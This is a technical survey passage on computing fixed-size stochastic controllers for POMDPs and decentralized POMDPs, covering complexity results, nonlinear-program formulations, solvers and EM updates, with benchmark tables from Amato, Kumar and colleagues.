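The same difficulty arises even for one agent with one node. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) call such an agent blind because it draws every action from the same distribution whatever it observes. Their program replaces the values with occupancies, the discounted share of time that the environment spends in each state. Each nonlinear term is a product of one occupancy and one action probability.

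Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best blind controller is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of finding a large independent set in a graph, meaning a set of points with no two joined by a line. In the corresponding decision problem, each point is both a state and an action, and choosing a point moves the environment to that state. The agent receives a penalty whenever it chooses the current state or one of its neighbours.

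After the first step, the current state is always the agent's previous choice. If the agent spreads its choices evenly over an independent set of k points, it never chooses two neighbours in a row, and it repeats a point with probability 1/k, so a larger independent set gives a lower cost. By a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no distribution has a lower cost than an even spread over the largest independent set. An algorithm that always found the lowest cost would therefore also give the size of that set, which is NP-hard to compute.

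The best probabilities can also be irrational. In a second construction, each state charges a cost at every step until the agent happens to choose that state's own exit action. The agent doesn't know which state it is in. With two equally likely states that cost 1 and 2 per step, and γ = 0.9, the agent should choose the first exit with probability

(11/(1 + √2) − 1)/9 ≈ 0.395

The lowest cost depends on the sum of the square roots of the costs. To decide whether a blind controller can meet a given target, an algorithm must determine whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. This is difficult because the sum and the whole number can be extremely close. When Vlassis and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that the comparison was in NP. For deterministic controllers, membership in NP is simple to show, because a computer can check a guessed controller by solving linear equations.

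These results carry over to teams, since a single agent is a special case. Deciding whether some stochastic controller of a given size reaches a target value is still much easier than the unrestricted problem, which is undecidable. For the blind controller, it amounts to deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, which known algorithms can do using a polynomial amount of memory.

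Vlassis and colleagues describe a special case that is easy to solve. Under every action, the environment is as likely to move from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and each state's reward is proportional to the probability of starting there. The value is then a convex function of the action probabilities, so its maximum lies at a corner, where the agent always takes the same action. A planner only needs to evaluate each action in turn. The two-state problem does not meet these conditions because its rewards also depend on the action.

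### Joint probabilities and the missing independence

The team programs of 2006 and 2007 used different variables. In *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, first presented in 2007, Amato and colleagues used one variable for the probability of each combination of actions, P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂), and one for the probability of each combination of next nodes. Every term in the value equation then has at most three unknown factors, whatever the number of agents.

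But the number of variables grows very quickly. If more agents joined the tiger problem, with the same actions and observations and three nodes each, the two forms would compare as follows:

| Agents | Variables with separate probabilities | Degree | Variables with joint probabilities | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 5 | 3,015 | 3 |
| 3 | 243 | 7 | 158,247 | 3 |
| 5 | 801 | 11 | about 459 million | 3 |

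Joint probabilities need extra constraints, because each agent must choose by itself. Amato and colleagues added linear "independence" constraints for this purpose. The workshop paper by Amato and colleagues writes them out for two agents. For agent 1's actions, the constraint is

Σ P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂) = Σ P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂*), for every a₁, q₁ and q₂

where both sums run over a₂, and q₂* is one fixed node of agent 2. It requires that the probability of agent 1's action not depend on agent 2's node. Similar constraints cover agent 2's actions and both agents' transitions.

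As printed, these constraints restrict only each agent's marginal probabilities, the probabilities of its own choices regardless of its partner's, so the two agents' choices can still be correlated. In the worked example, each agent has only one node, so q₂ and q₂* are the same node and the constraint equates a sum with itself. The planner may therefore give probability ½ to both agents choosing A and ½ to both choosing B. This is the shared fair coin, which is worth 0 and which two separate agents cannot reproduce.

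The program's global solution goes slightly further. The formula for z(1) still holds, but u and v can now be any two probabilities whose sum is at most 1. Because z(1) rises with v, the best choice makes the sum exactly 1, which gives

z(1) = −100 + 380u − 360u²

The maximum is about 0.28, at u = 19/36. The best one-node controller for the original single-agent problem has the same probability and value. Two agents that choose separately cannot exceed −49.3. The 2007 paper's theorem, that an optimal solution gives optimal controllers for the given size, is therefore false for the program as printed.

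Adding more linear constraints would not fix this, because linear constraints always describe a convex set. Any correct set of constraints must allow both agents to choose A with certainty and also allow both to choose B with certainty. If the constraints are linear, they also allow the point halfway between these two, which is the shared coin.

The constraints as printed amount to what physicists call no-signalling conditions, so with more nodes they can even allow correlations that no shared random numbers could produce.

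The 2010 form solves the problem by leaving out the joint probabilities. Each agent has its own variables, and the value equation multiplies them. If pᵢ is the probability that agent i chooses A, imitating the shared coin would require p₁p₂ = ½ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = ½, which leaves no probability for a mismatch. The probability that agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B is p₁(1 − p₂), which is zero only if p₁ = 0 or p₂ = 1. In the first case the agents never both choose A, and in the second they never both choose B. The product form therefore guarantees independence, but if actions and transitions have separate variables, its degree rises with each added agent.

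It is unclear how far the flaw affected the 2007 experiments, but it cannot explain the value of 9.1 on the broadcast channel. Agent 1 can earn this without correlation by always sending while agent 2 never sends. The first message is certain to be there and each later one is there with probability 0.9, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.1.

### Nodes with fixed actions

The planner can make the program smaller by assigning each node an action in advance. In the version Amato and colleagues described in 2010, the action at the start node is still random, every other node has one fixed action, and all transitions remain stochastic.

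An agent can still randomize its actions by choosing at random which node to enter. Suppose it moves to node q′ with probability 0.6 and there chooses action A or B with equal probability. The planner can split q′ into one node for A and one for B, and have the agent enter each with probability 0.3, without changing the agent's behavior. Only the start node keeps its random choice of action, because the agent makes no transition before its first action.

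This conversion may require many more nodes. An agent with three nodes and three actions could need nine fixed-action nodes plus the start node. Amato and colleagues write that the restriction loses "very little or no expressiveness", which is true if the planner can add nodes and assign the right actions to them. For a given number of nodes, the restricted program's optimum is never higher than the full program's.

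The saving comes from having fewer controller probabilities and shorter equations. In box pushing with seven nodes per agent, the full program has 2,016 controller probabilities and the restricted one has 708. Both have 4,900 value variables. When both agents are in nodes with fixed actions, the value equation covers one pair of actions instead of 16, and its degree drops from 5 to 3. For each state, the equations for all pairs of nodes cover a total of 100 action pairs instead of 784.

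An earlier version for a single agent, in *Optimizing Fixed-Size Stochastic Controllers for POMDPs* by Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, also fixed the action of the start node. It gave that node the action with the highest expected immediate reward at the start, and assigned the available actions to the remaining nodes in rotation. With four actions and nine nodes, the start node's action appears three times and every other action twice. Only the transition probabilities and the values remain unknown. Amato and colleagues expected a controller of a given size to do worse than one whose actions were free to vary, but hoped that the simpler program would make it possible to find larger and better ones.

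The 2010 article suggests another saving, letting the start node lead to at most one node for each fixed action. Its reasoning is that nodes with the same action are interchangeable, since the planner could renumber them. This is true if the agent only ever moves from the start node to one of them. But an agent in the tiger problem may need to listen again after its first sound, entering one listening node if the sound came from the left and another if it came from the right. If the start node led to only one listening node, the agent would forget what it had heard.

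The planner also has to guess how often each action should appear. In the 2010 experiments, Amato and colleagues assigned the actions in rotation if there were more nodes than actions, and at random otherwise. In the tiger problem, rotation assigns a door-opening action to about two thirds of the fixed nodes, although a good agent listens most of the time.

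## Solvers for the nonlinear program and their results

The nonlinear program defines the best joint controller of a given size but doesn't specify how to find it. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein used general-purpose solvers on it, which accept almost any smooth objective and constraints. The solvers they used can stop at a local optimum. Other solvers can prove that a solution is globally optimal, but may take far too long to do so.

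### Passing the program to a solver

A planner writes the program in a modelling language, whose notation resembles ordinary algebra. Amato and colleagues used a language named AMPL. In AMPL, the two-agent problem with one node per agent takes a few lines:

```
var p1 >= 0, <= 1;
var p2 >= 0, <= 1;
var z1 >= -100, <= 100;
var z2 >= -100, <= 100;
maximize Value: z1;
subject to State1:
  z1 = p1*p2*(10 + 0.9*z2) + (1 - p1*p2)*(-10 + 0.9*z1);
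subject to State2:
  z2 = (1-p1)*(1-p2)*(10 + 0.9*z1)
     + (1 - (1-p1)*(1-p2))*(-10 + 0.9*z2);
```

Here p1 and p2 are the agents' probabilities of choosing A, and z1 and z2 are the values from the two states. The bounds of −100 and 100 are the values of earning the worst and the best reward forever. Amato and colleagues added such bounds to their single-agent programs in 2010 because the bounds slightly improved the solver's performance.

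For a larger problem, the planner writes each type of constraint once, indexed by nodes, states and observations, and puts the numbers in a separate data file. The same model then works for the tiger problem and box pushing.

Amato and colleagues sent their programs to the NEOS Server, a free internet service that runs many solvers on its own machines. In the 2006 experiments, NEOS also calculated the derivatives of the constraints, which solvers need. In 2010 it limited each job to eight hours and about 400 MB of memory, and these limits determined how large the controllers in the experiments could be.

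### Sequential quadratic programming

The solvers in these experiments, filter and snopt, both use sequential quadratic programming. This method replaces the nonlinear program with a series of easier ones, each with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Let f be the objective, and let c(x) = 0 stand for the value equations, with all terms moved to one side. One iteration has four steps:

1. At the current point x, replace each equation by its linear approximation c(x) + ∇c(x)·d = 0, where d is the step the solver is about to choose.
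2. Build a quadratic model of the Lagrangian, f(x) − Σ λc(x). The multipliers λ measure how much the objective would change if the equations shifted slightly.
3. Find the step d that maximizes this model subject to the linear equations and the bounds on the variables. The solution also gives new multipliers.
4. Test the point x + d. If it fails the test, try a shorter step.

The solver repeats these steps until no small change is expected to improve the solution. The program's objective is linear, so all the nonlinearity comes from the value equations.

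The single-agent two-state problem illustrates a solver step. Suppose the controller has one node and always chooses A₁, so p, the probability of A₁, is 1 and the value from state 1 is −80. In the linear equations, lowering p by t raises this value by 340t. The curvature term subtracts 360t², so the model is highest at t = 340/720 ≈ 0.47. The new p is about 0.53, which is the best probability for a one-node controller.

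But the linear equations also set the value variable to −80 + 340 × 0.47 ≈ 80.6, while the true value of this controller is 0.28. Both value equations are now off by 8.0. A second step leaves p unchanged and corrects the values. The solver converges in two steps because the value in this problem is a quadratic function of p. Larger controllers need many more steps.

A solver therefore needs a rule for points that improve the objective but violate the equations, and filter and snopt use different rules. The solver filter records the objective and total constraint violation of earlier points. It rejects a new point if some earlier point was at least as good on both counts. In the example, the first step raises the objective from −80 to 80.6 and the violation from zero to 16. Neither point is better on both counts, so filter can accept the step, provided the violation stays below a set limit.

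The solver snopt combines the objective and the equations' errors into a single number, called a merit function. It corrects the objective by each equation's error times its multiplier and subtracts a penalty for the squared errors. The multipliers of the value equations are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state, which add up to 10 at γ = 0.9. Before the penalty, the merit of the new point is 80.6 − 10 × 8.0 ≈ 0.3, which is the controller's true value. This is far above −80, so snopt accepts the step unless the penalty is large. According to the NEOS Server documentation, snopt improves the merit function along each search direction so that it converges from any starting point.

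Amato and colleagues compared the two solvers in their 2006 workshop paper. With four nodes per agent, snopt was faster on all three test problems:

| Problem | snopt | filter |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 188 s | 4,061 s |
| Recycling robots | 523 s | 635 s |
| Meeting in a grid | 873 s | 2,098 s |

The solvers found controllers of equal value on the broadcast channel and of similar value in the grid. On the recycling robots, the filter solver did better with two and three nodes.

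### Interior-point methods

Interior-point solvers keep every probability strictly between 0 and 1 until the end. They add a barrier term to the objective, so that the problem becomes to maximize

f(x) + μ Σ ln(xⱼ)

subject to the same equations. The sum runs over all variables that must not be negative. The logarithm falls without limit as a variable approaches zero, which keeps the search away from the boundary. The solver finds an approximate solution for one value of μ, lowers μ, and continues from there. As μ approaches zero, so does the influence of the barrier. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations, which is often cheaper than a quadratic program when there are many bounds.

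IPOPT is an open-source solver of this kind. NEOS Server's *NEOS Interfaces to Ipopt* describes it as a primal-dual interior-point method, which updates the variables and multipliers together. It uses a filter to accept or reject steps. The commercial solver KNITRO also offers interior-point methods, and NEOS Server's *NEOS Interfaces to Knitro* lists a feature that runs the search from many starting points in parallel.

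The barrier can affect which local optimum the solver finds. In the problem with two agents and one node each, a large μ pushes both probabilities of A towards 0.5. As μ falls, the solution moves from there to 0.54, the global optimum. In another problem, the path from the centre could lead to a poor local optimum instead.

### What a local solver guarantees

Under suitable conditions, all four solvers converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a local optimum. They give no bound on how far this point is from the fixed-size optimum. They can also return a point that violates the constraints, but for this program the planner can easily repair it by rescaling the probabilities if necessary and solving linear equations for the true values. The result is a valid controller whose value is a lower bound on the fixed-size optimum.

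The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point. In the problem with two agents and one node each, "always A" is a local optimum with a value of −80 from state 1. If both agents always choose B, the value is −100, the lowest possible. Every first derivative is still zero there, because the team leaves state 1 only if both agents choose A, so a change by one agent alone has no effect on the value. A solver that checks only first-order conditions can stop at either point. If it starts with both probabilities near 0.5, it can climb to −49.3.

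Running the solver from several random starts reduces this risk. If one start in five leads to the best controller, ten starts find it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. In practice a planner would keep the best of the ten results. Amato and colleagues mostly report the mean, which measures the solver more fairly but understates what ten runs can achieve. An earlier version of their 2010 article gives both figures for Aloha, a single-agent network problem. The mean for six-node controllers was 1,211.67, and one controller of that size, found in about 20 minutes, had a value of 1,217.11. HSVI2, a leading method that plans for sampled beliefs, reached 1,212.92 after 15 hours and needed more than 15,000 vectors to store its plan.

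### Proving that a solution is global

A global solver must also rule out better solutions elsewhere. Amato and colleagues considered difference-of-convex programming, which writes the objective and every constraint as one convex function minus another. For a product of two unknowns, such a form is

xz = ¼(x + z)² − ¼(x − z)²

Amato and colleagues showed that the programs for one agent and for a team can both be written using differences of convex functions. Their proof relies on a theorem by Horst and Tuy that any function with continuous second derivatives is a difference of convex functions. The theorem applies to polynomials because they have continuous derivatives of every order. Under mild conditions, algorithms for such programs converge to a global optimum. Amato and colleagues thought the result had "mostly theoretical significance" and doubted that the solvers of the time could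 handle even small POMDPs this way.

Current global solvers, including BARON, SCIP and Gurobi, use spatial branch and bound. They replace each product of unknowns with a new variable and enclose it between linear functions. If w stands for pz, with p between 0 and 1 and z between −100 and 100, the solver requires

w ≥ −100p

w ≥ z + 100p − 100

w ≤ 100p

w ≤ z − 100p + 100

The true product always satisfies these inequalities, but so do other values of w. The relaxed problem is linear, so the solver can find its global optimum, which is an upper bound on the value of any controller. If the bound is too high, the solver splits the range of some variable in two and repeats the calculation for each part, where the linear functions fit the product more closely. It discards any part whose bound is below the value of a controller it has already found. When the highest remaining bound is within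 a chosen tolerance of the value of the best controller found, the solver has proved that this controller is optimal to within that tolerance.

The first bounds can be very weak. For the single-agent problem with one node, the optimum from state 1 is 0.28, but the relaxation with the inequalities above gives a bound of 98.2. Splitting the range of p at 0.5 gives bounds of 80.2 and 83.3 for the two halves. Real solvers also tighten the ranges in other ways. This problem has only three unknowns, but a program with hundreds may need an enormous number of splits, because the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

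Products of more than two unknowns need extra variables. In the two-agent value equation, a term can multiply two action probabilities, two transition probabilities and a value. The solver can define a as the product of the action probabilities, b as the product of the transition probabilities, and c as ab, and then multiply c by the value. Every constraint is then at most quadratic, but each extra product has its own relaxation, and the looseness accumulates.

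### Solvers available in 2026

Planners can still use all the solvers named so far. The NEOS Server lists filter, IPOPT and the global solver Couenne, all with AMPL input. AMPL still lists filter and refers users to NEOS for it. Of the other solvers, AMPL lists IPOPT and Couenne as open source and snopt, KNITRO, BARON and Gurobi as commercial. AMPL's *Commercial and Open-Source Solvers* describes a free Community Edition that works with open-source solvers, including SCIP, and a trial licence for commercial ones, including Gurobi and BARON.

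| Solver | Method | Type of optimum | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| filter | Sequential quadratic programming | Local | Through NEOS |
| snopt | Sequential quadratic programming | Local | Commercial, also on NEOS |
| IPOPT | Interior point | Local | Open source |
| KNITRO | Interior point and others | Local, with multiple starts | Commercial, also on NEOS |
| Couenne | Spatial branch and bound | Global | Open source |
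| SCIP | Spatial branch and bound | Global | Open source |
| BARON | Spatial branch and bound | Global | Commercial, trial available |
| Gurobi | Spatial branch and bound | Global | Commercial, trial available |

AMPL markets BARON and Gurobi as global solvers for non-convex problems. GAMS, a rival modelling system, lists SCIP, LINDO and Xpress as deterministic global solvers in its solver table. All of these solvers can accept the team program's polynomial constraints, because the planner can rewrite them as quadratic constraints if a solver requires it.

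NEOS has also raised its memory limit. NEOSServer.jl, a Julia package for sending problems to NEOS, lists limits of eight hours, 3 GB of memory and a 16 MB file. The memory limit is more than seven times what Amato and colleagues had in 2010.

### How hard the fixed-size problem is

Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best stochastic controller is NP-hard even with one agent and one node, so better software can't remove the worst case. The difficulty comes from allowing stochastic actions, since the best deterministic one-node controller is easy to find by evaluating each action in turn.

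A closely related problem is to decide whether an agent can reach a goal state with at least a given probability. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) later studied this problem for Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, where choosing the probabilities is equivalent to choosing a controller of fixed size for a POMDP. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, they proved that the problem is complete for ETR (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) states the same conclusion for POMDP policies.

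The discounted problem is also in ETR, because the nonlinear program is a system of polynomial constraints and the planner can add one requiring the value to reach a target. The completeness proof concerns the undiscounted probability of reaching a goal, so it does not automatically apply to the discounted problem.

A finite horizon makes the problem easier if the controller may use different probabilities at each step. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, show that some deterministic controller of the given size is then optimal for a single agent, and that the decision problem is NP-complete. Randomness no longer helps because the agent never uses the same probability twice. If the controller must do well in the worst of several possible environments, randomness can help again, and the problem becomes ETR-complete.

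Vlassis and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a controller that is only close to the best one. This question is more relevant to numerical solvers, which always work to a tolerance. NP-hardness also does not mean every instance is difficult, so experiments are needed to show how solvers perform on particular problems.

### The 2006 and 2007 experiments

Amato and colleagues used the same basic design throughout their experiments. For each controller size, they drew ten random deterministic controllers, ran the solver from each until it converged, and averaged the values and running times. They compared the results with bounded policy iteration for teams, which improves one node at a time. From 2007, they also tested both methods with a two-state correlation device.

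On the broadcast channel, the nonlinear program had a mean value of 9.1 at every size:

| Method | 1 node per agent | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded policy iteration | 4.687 | 4.068 | 8.637 | 7.857 |
| The same with a device | 6.290 | 7.749 | 7.781 | 8.165 |
| Nonlinear program | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Since 9.1 was also the highest value any method found, the solver must have done about equally well from all ten starting points. Bounded policy iteration often missed the simple policy that achieves this value, in which only agent 1 ever sends.

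With four nodes, filter took 4,061 seconds and bounded policy iteration took 5 seconds. But this comparison is a poor guide to the time needed to find a good controller, because filter found one with a single node in about a second.

With one-node controllers on the recycling robots problem, the filter solver's mean values were 195 per cent higher than those of bounded policy iteration without a correlation device. With four-node controllers they were only 26 per cent higher, as bounded policy iteration made use of the extra memory. When, in 2007, Amato and colleagues let bounded policy iteration grow its controllers to 18 nodes, or 14 with a device, its values came fairly close to those of the nonlinear program, which needed at most five nodes.

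In the grid problem, the nonlinear program achieved nearly twice the value of bounded policy iteration without a correlation device. With two nodes it was also faster, taking 4 or 5 seconds depending on the solver, compared with 8 for bounded policy iteration. With four nodes it was slower, taking 873 seconds with snopt, compared with 118 for bounded policy iteration.

The two methods differed most on the tiger problem. Bounded policy iteration never had a mean value above −50, even with 22 nodes per agent and runs of more than 5,000 seconds, while a team that only listens gets −20. Large penalties for opening the wrong door pulled down the means, but even the best run of bounded policy iteration was worse than the nonlinear program's mean. A random deterministic controller opens a door in about two thirds of its nodes, so most runs began with a very bad policy that bounded backups could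 not repair.

The 2006 and 2007 programs used joint probabilities, and their constraints as printed could let the agents correlate their choices without a device. The program in the 2010 experiments gives each agent separate probabilities, so those experiments are better evidence.

### The 2010 experiments

For the 2010 article, Amato and colleagues used snopt and added box pushing, which has 100 states. They also tested programs with fixed actions, in which only the start node chooses its action at random. These are the mean values for box pushing, where a dash means that there was no solution or that the method did not apply:

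| Nodes per agent | Nonlinear program | With device | Fixed actions | Fixed actions with device | Bounded policy iteration | The same with device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 6.3 | – | – | −10.4 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 39.8 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | – | 18.8 | 25.6 | 7.9 | – |
| 5 | – | – | 53.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | – |
| 6 | – | – | 73.2 | – | – | – |
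| 7 | – | – | 80.5 | – | – | – |

On this problem, the nonlinear program found better solutions than bounded policy iteration and ran faster. With three nodes, it reached a value of 46.3 in 683 seconds, while bounded policy iteration reached 9.4 in 4,094 seconds. Bounded policy iteration has to solve many linear programs, and these also grow large on this problem.

Fixing the actions allowed larger controllers to be solved for. The seven-node program took only 256 seconds and gave the highest value in the table, 80.5. That is less than half the upper bound of 183.9 for a central planner. However, the bound is loose, and these experiments cannot show how much of the gap better controllers could close.

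The choice of fixed actions mattered as much as the number of nodes. In the published article, Amato and colleagues assigned the actions at random and obtained results of −6.3, 5.1 and 18.8 for controllers with two, three and four nodes. In the earlier version, they used a greedy first action and rotation instead, and obtained 19.7, 44.9 and 54.2.

The value of 54.2 also shows that snopt did not always find the best controller of a given size. A four-node controller with fixed actions is a feasible solution of the full four-node program, so that program's optimum is at least 54.2. Snopt's mean over ten runs of that program was 50.6, so at least one run stopped more than 3 below the optimum.

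The other three problems were easier. On the recycling robots, bounded policy iteration levelled off at a value of around 27, while the general form of the nonlinear program approached 32 with very small controllers, often in less than a minute. An exact search for deterministic controllers did about as well with three nodes but could not handle four. In the grid problem, all methods nearly reached their highest values after about a minute.

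The article also compared the single-agent program with leading POMDP methods. On four standard benchmarks, its results were competitive but not the best. In the game of tag (870 states), snopt could solve for at most two controller nodes, or seven with fixed actions. The program did better when the task never ended and the discount factor was close to 1. In the Hallway maze with γ = 0.999, an 18-node controller with fixed actions reached a value of 51.98 in about three minutes, while HSVI2 reached 48.45 in an hour. Methods that plan backwards one step at a time need many steps when distant rewards matter, but a small controller can repeat its behaviour.

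### When the correlation device paid

The device clearly helped in the tiger problem in both 2007 and 2010. One likely reason is that the agents can use a shared signal to time opening a door together, which leaves more nodes for remembering what they have heard. But a larger controller without a device could also do well. In the earlier version of the 2010 article, the best tiger controller had 19 nodes with fixed actions and no device, and the second best had seven nodes and a device.

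The gains were smaller on the other problems. The device made no difference on the broadcast channel. On the recycling robots, it helped small controllers in 2007, but the benefit disappeared as controllers grew. In 2010 it helped on that problem only when the actions were fixed. The device raised values somewhat in the grid problem.

Box pushing allows a comparison between adding a two-state device and adding a node to each controller:

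| Starting controller | With a device added | With a node added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node, value −1.6 | 6.3 in 21 s | 32.0 in 115 s |
| 2 nodes, value 32.0 | 39.8 in 314 s | 46.3 in 683 s |
| 3 nodes, value 46.3 | 50.8 in 1,948 s | 50.6 in 5,176 s |

For the two smaller controllers, adding a node raised the value considerably more than adding a correlation device, although it took longer. At three nodes, the two additions gave almost the same value, and the device took less than half the time. With fixed actions, however, a device was not worth the extra solving time. At five nodes, the device left the mean value at 53.1 and raised the solving time from 92 to 12,189 seconds, while two more nodes raised the value to 80.5.

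In some cases, such as two-node controllers with fixed actions, adding the device lowered the mean. A team can always ignore its device, so adding one cannot lower the optimum for controllers of a fixed size. The solver must have found worse local optima in the larger program.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The times are rough because the load on the NEOS machines varied, and for the team problems Amato and colleagues published means of ten runs without the spread. All the team problems had two agents and at most 100 states. Amato and colleagues expected the number of local optima to grow with the number of agents. They thought their program would still avoid many of these optima, but did not test the program on larger teams.

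## Expectation maximisation and other forms of controller, 2010 to 2015

General-purpose solvers ran out of time or memory once controllers had more than a few nodes. From 2010 on, some researchers replaced the solver with update formulas made for controllers. Others redesigned the controllers so that a few nodes could do more, or so that many nodes would take less computation to optimize.

Kumar and Zilberstein (2012) derived such formulas from expectation maximization (EM) in *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization*, first presented in 2010. Statisticians use EM to fit models with hidden variables by looking for the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Kumar and Zilberstein adapted work by Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey on planning for single agents.

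### Turning value into a likelihood

Planning has no observed data, so the method invents some. It first rescales every reward to lie between 0 and 1:

R̂(s, a₁, a₂) = (R(s, a₁, a₂) − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

where Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest rewards in the problem. Now imagine that the team acts up to a random final step T, which has probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and that only this step counts. The team then succeeds with probability R̂ and otherwise fails. The likelihood L is the overall probability of success:

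L = Σ (1 − γ)γᵀ P(success | T)

The discount has become the probability of each horizon. L is therefore a rescaled form of the team's value:

V = [Rmin + (Rmax − Rmin) L] / (1 − γ)

A controller maximises the likelihood L exactly when it maximises the value V. In the two-agent, two-state problem with R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the team succeeds if the state changes at the final step, and V = 200L − 100. Two agents that flip separate fair coins have L = 0.25 and V = −50.

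### Deriving an update

Let h be a complete successful history, including its length and every state, node, action and observation. If θ stands for all the controller probabilities, L(θ) is the sum of P(h; θ) over all such histories. Each history's share of the total is w(h) = P(h; θ)/L(θ). For any new probabilities θ′, Jensen's inequality gives

ln L(θ′) ≥ Σ w(h) ln [P(h; θ′)/w(h)]

with equality if θ′ = θ. EM chooses the θ′ that maximizes the right-hand side. The result is at least as high as the right-hand side at θ, which equals ln L(θ), so neither the likelihood nor the value can fall.

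The maximization is easy because P(h; θ′) is a product, whose logarithm is a sum with separate terms for each agent and node. The terms for agent 1's actions in node q₁ are proportional to

Σ N(q₁, a₁) ln P′(a₁ | q₁)

where the sum runs over actions, and N(q₁, a₁) is the expected number of times that agent 1 takes a₁ in q₁, counting only successful histories. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum is at

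P′(a₁ | q₁) = N(q₁, a₁) / Σ N(q₁, b)

with the sum over all actions b.

To compute N, the planner uses two sets of numbers called messages. The forward message αₜ(q₁, q₂, s) is the probability that the agents are in nodes q₁ and q₂ and the environment is in state s at step t. The backward message β_τ(q₁, q₂, s) is the probability of success from that combination with τ steps to go. The planner computes forward messages step by step from the start, and backward messages from the final step back. It then forms the weighted sums

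α̂ = Σ (1 − γ)γᵗ αₜ and β̂ = Σ (1 − γ)γ^τ β_τ

An action at step t may be the final one, in which case it succeeds with probability R̂. Otherwise the history continues to step t + 1 with some number τ of steps still to go, so T = t + 1 + τ. The probability of this horizon factorizes:

(1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹⁺^τ = γ/(1 − γ) · (1 − γ)γᵗ · (1 − γ)γ^τ

The sums over t and τ therefore separate, which gives

N(q₁, a₁) = P(a₁ | q₁) Σ α̂(q₁, q₂, s) P(a₂ | q₂) [ R̂(s, a₁, a₂) + γ/(1 − γ) Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) P(q₁′ | q₁, o₁) P(q₂′ | q₂, o₂) β̂(q₁′, q₂′, s′) ]

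The outer sum runs over q₂, s and a₂, and the inner sum runs over the next state, both observations and both next nodes. These controllers have no correlation device, and the next node does not depend on the action.

Since β̂/(1 − γ) is the value computed with scaled rewards, the bracketed term is the team's expected scaled return after a₁. The update multiplies each action's old probability by its average return and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula for node transitions has the same form.

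In the two-state problem, suppose each agent chooses A with probability 0.5 and the team starts in state 1. The average scaled return is 2.545 for A and 2.455 for B, so the new probability of A is 0.5 × 2.545/2.5 ≈ 0.509. When both agents make this change, the value rises from −50 to −49.7. Further iterations approach the one-node optimum of −49.3.

### Where EM stops

EM can also converge to a poor local optimum, such as always choosing A in the same problem. If both agents start with a probability of choosing B below about 0.006, that probability shrinks at every iteration, eventually by a factor of about 0.9 each time.

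The update also only multiplies existing probabilities, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every deterministic controller is therefore a fixed point, whether or not it is a local optimum. In the single-agent version of the problem, EM never improves an agent that always chooses A₁. If A₂ started with even a tiny probability, the first iteration would multiply that probability by about 18.

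Best responses are often deterministic, and EM cannot leave a deterministic controller unless the planner first adds some noise. This weakens an argument made in 2015. *Probabilistic Inference Techniques for Scalable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint, 2015) states that EM ends at a stationary point of the value function and could improve any best-response solution that is not at such a point.

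### Cost and results for two agents

With N nodes per agent, computing the transition probabilities for one iteration takes time proportional to N⁴|S|²|A|²|Ω|². Kumar and Zilberstein note that usually fewer than ten next states are possible after a given state, joint action and joint observation, so skipping the impossible ones can reduce the |S|² factor to a small multiple of |S|.

EM needs neither derivatives nor a general method for handling constraints. After any iteration, the planner can stop and use the current controllers. But EM may take hundreds or thousands of small steps, while a solver such as SNOPT uses curvature to take longer ones.

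Kumar and Zilberstein averaged ten runs from random starts and compared EM with snopt on the nonlinear program and with bounded policy iteration:

| Problem | EM | Nonlinear program | Bounded policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 9.05 | 9.1 | 4.1 to 8.6 |
| Recycling robots | 62 | 51 | 55 |
| Meeting in a grid | 7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Two-agent tiger | −19 | −3 | −77 |
| Mars rovers | 9.9 | 8.1 | −1.2 |

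In the Mars rovers problem, two rovers coordinate experiments at several sites. The problem has 256 states, and each rover has six actions and eight observations. On box pushing, EM did better than the nonlinear program when each agent's controller had two nodes, and slightly worse when it had three.

The values for the recycling robots are about twice those in other experiments, so they must be for a different version of the problem. The nonlinear program's value of 3.3 on the grid problem is also well below the 4.8 that Amato and colleagues had reported for two nodes. The table is therefore better evidence that EM was competitive than that it was superior.

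EM took about a second on the small problems with one-node or two-node controllers, as did snopt. EM was slower on the large problems. A later test measured 1,320 seconds for three-node controllers on box pushing and 9,450 seconds on the Mars rovers.

EM's result on the tiger problem is hardly better than always listening. Kumar and Zilberstein attribute this to the scaling of rewards. The worst penalty is so large that values of −19 and −3 correspond to likelihoods of 0.813 and 0.827. Scaling cannot change which controller is best, but it affects the search, because multiplying the probabilities by nearly equal scaled returns barely changes them.

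### More than two agents

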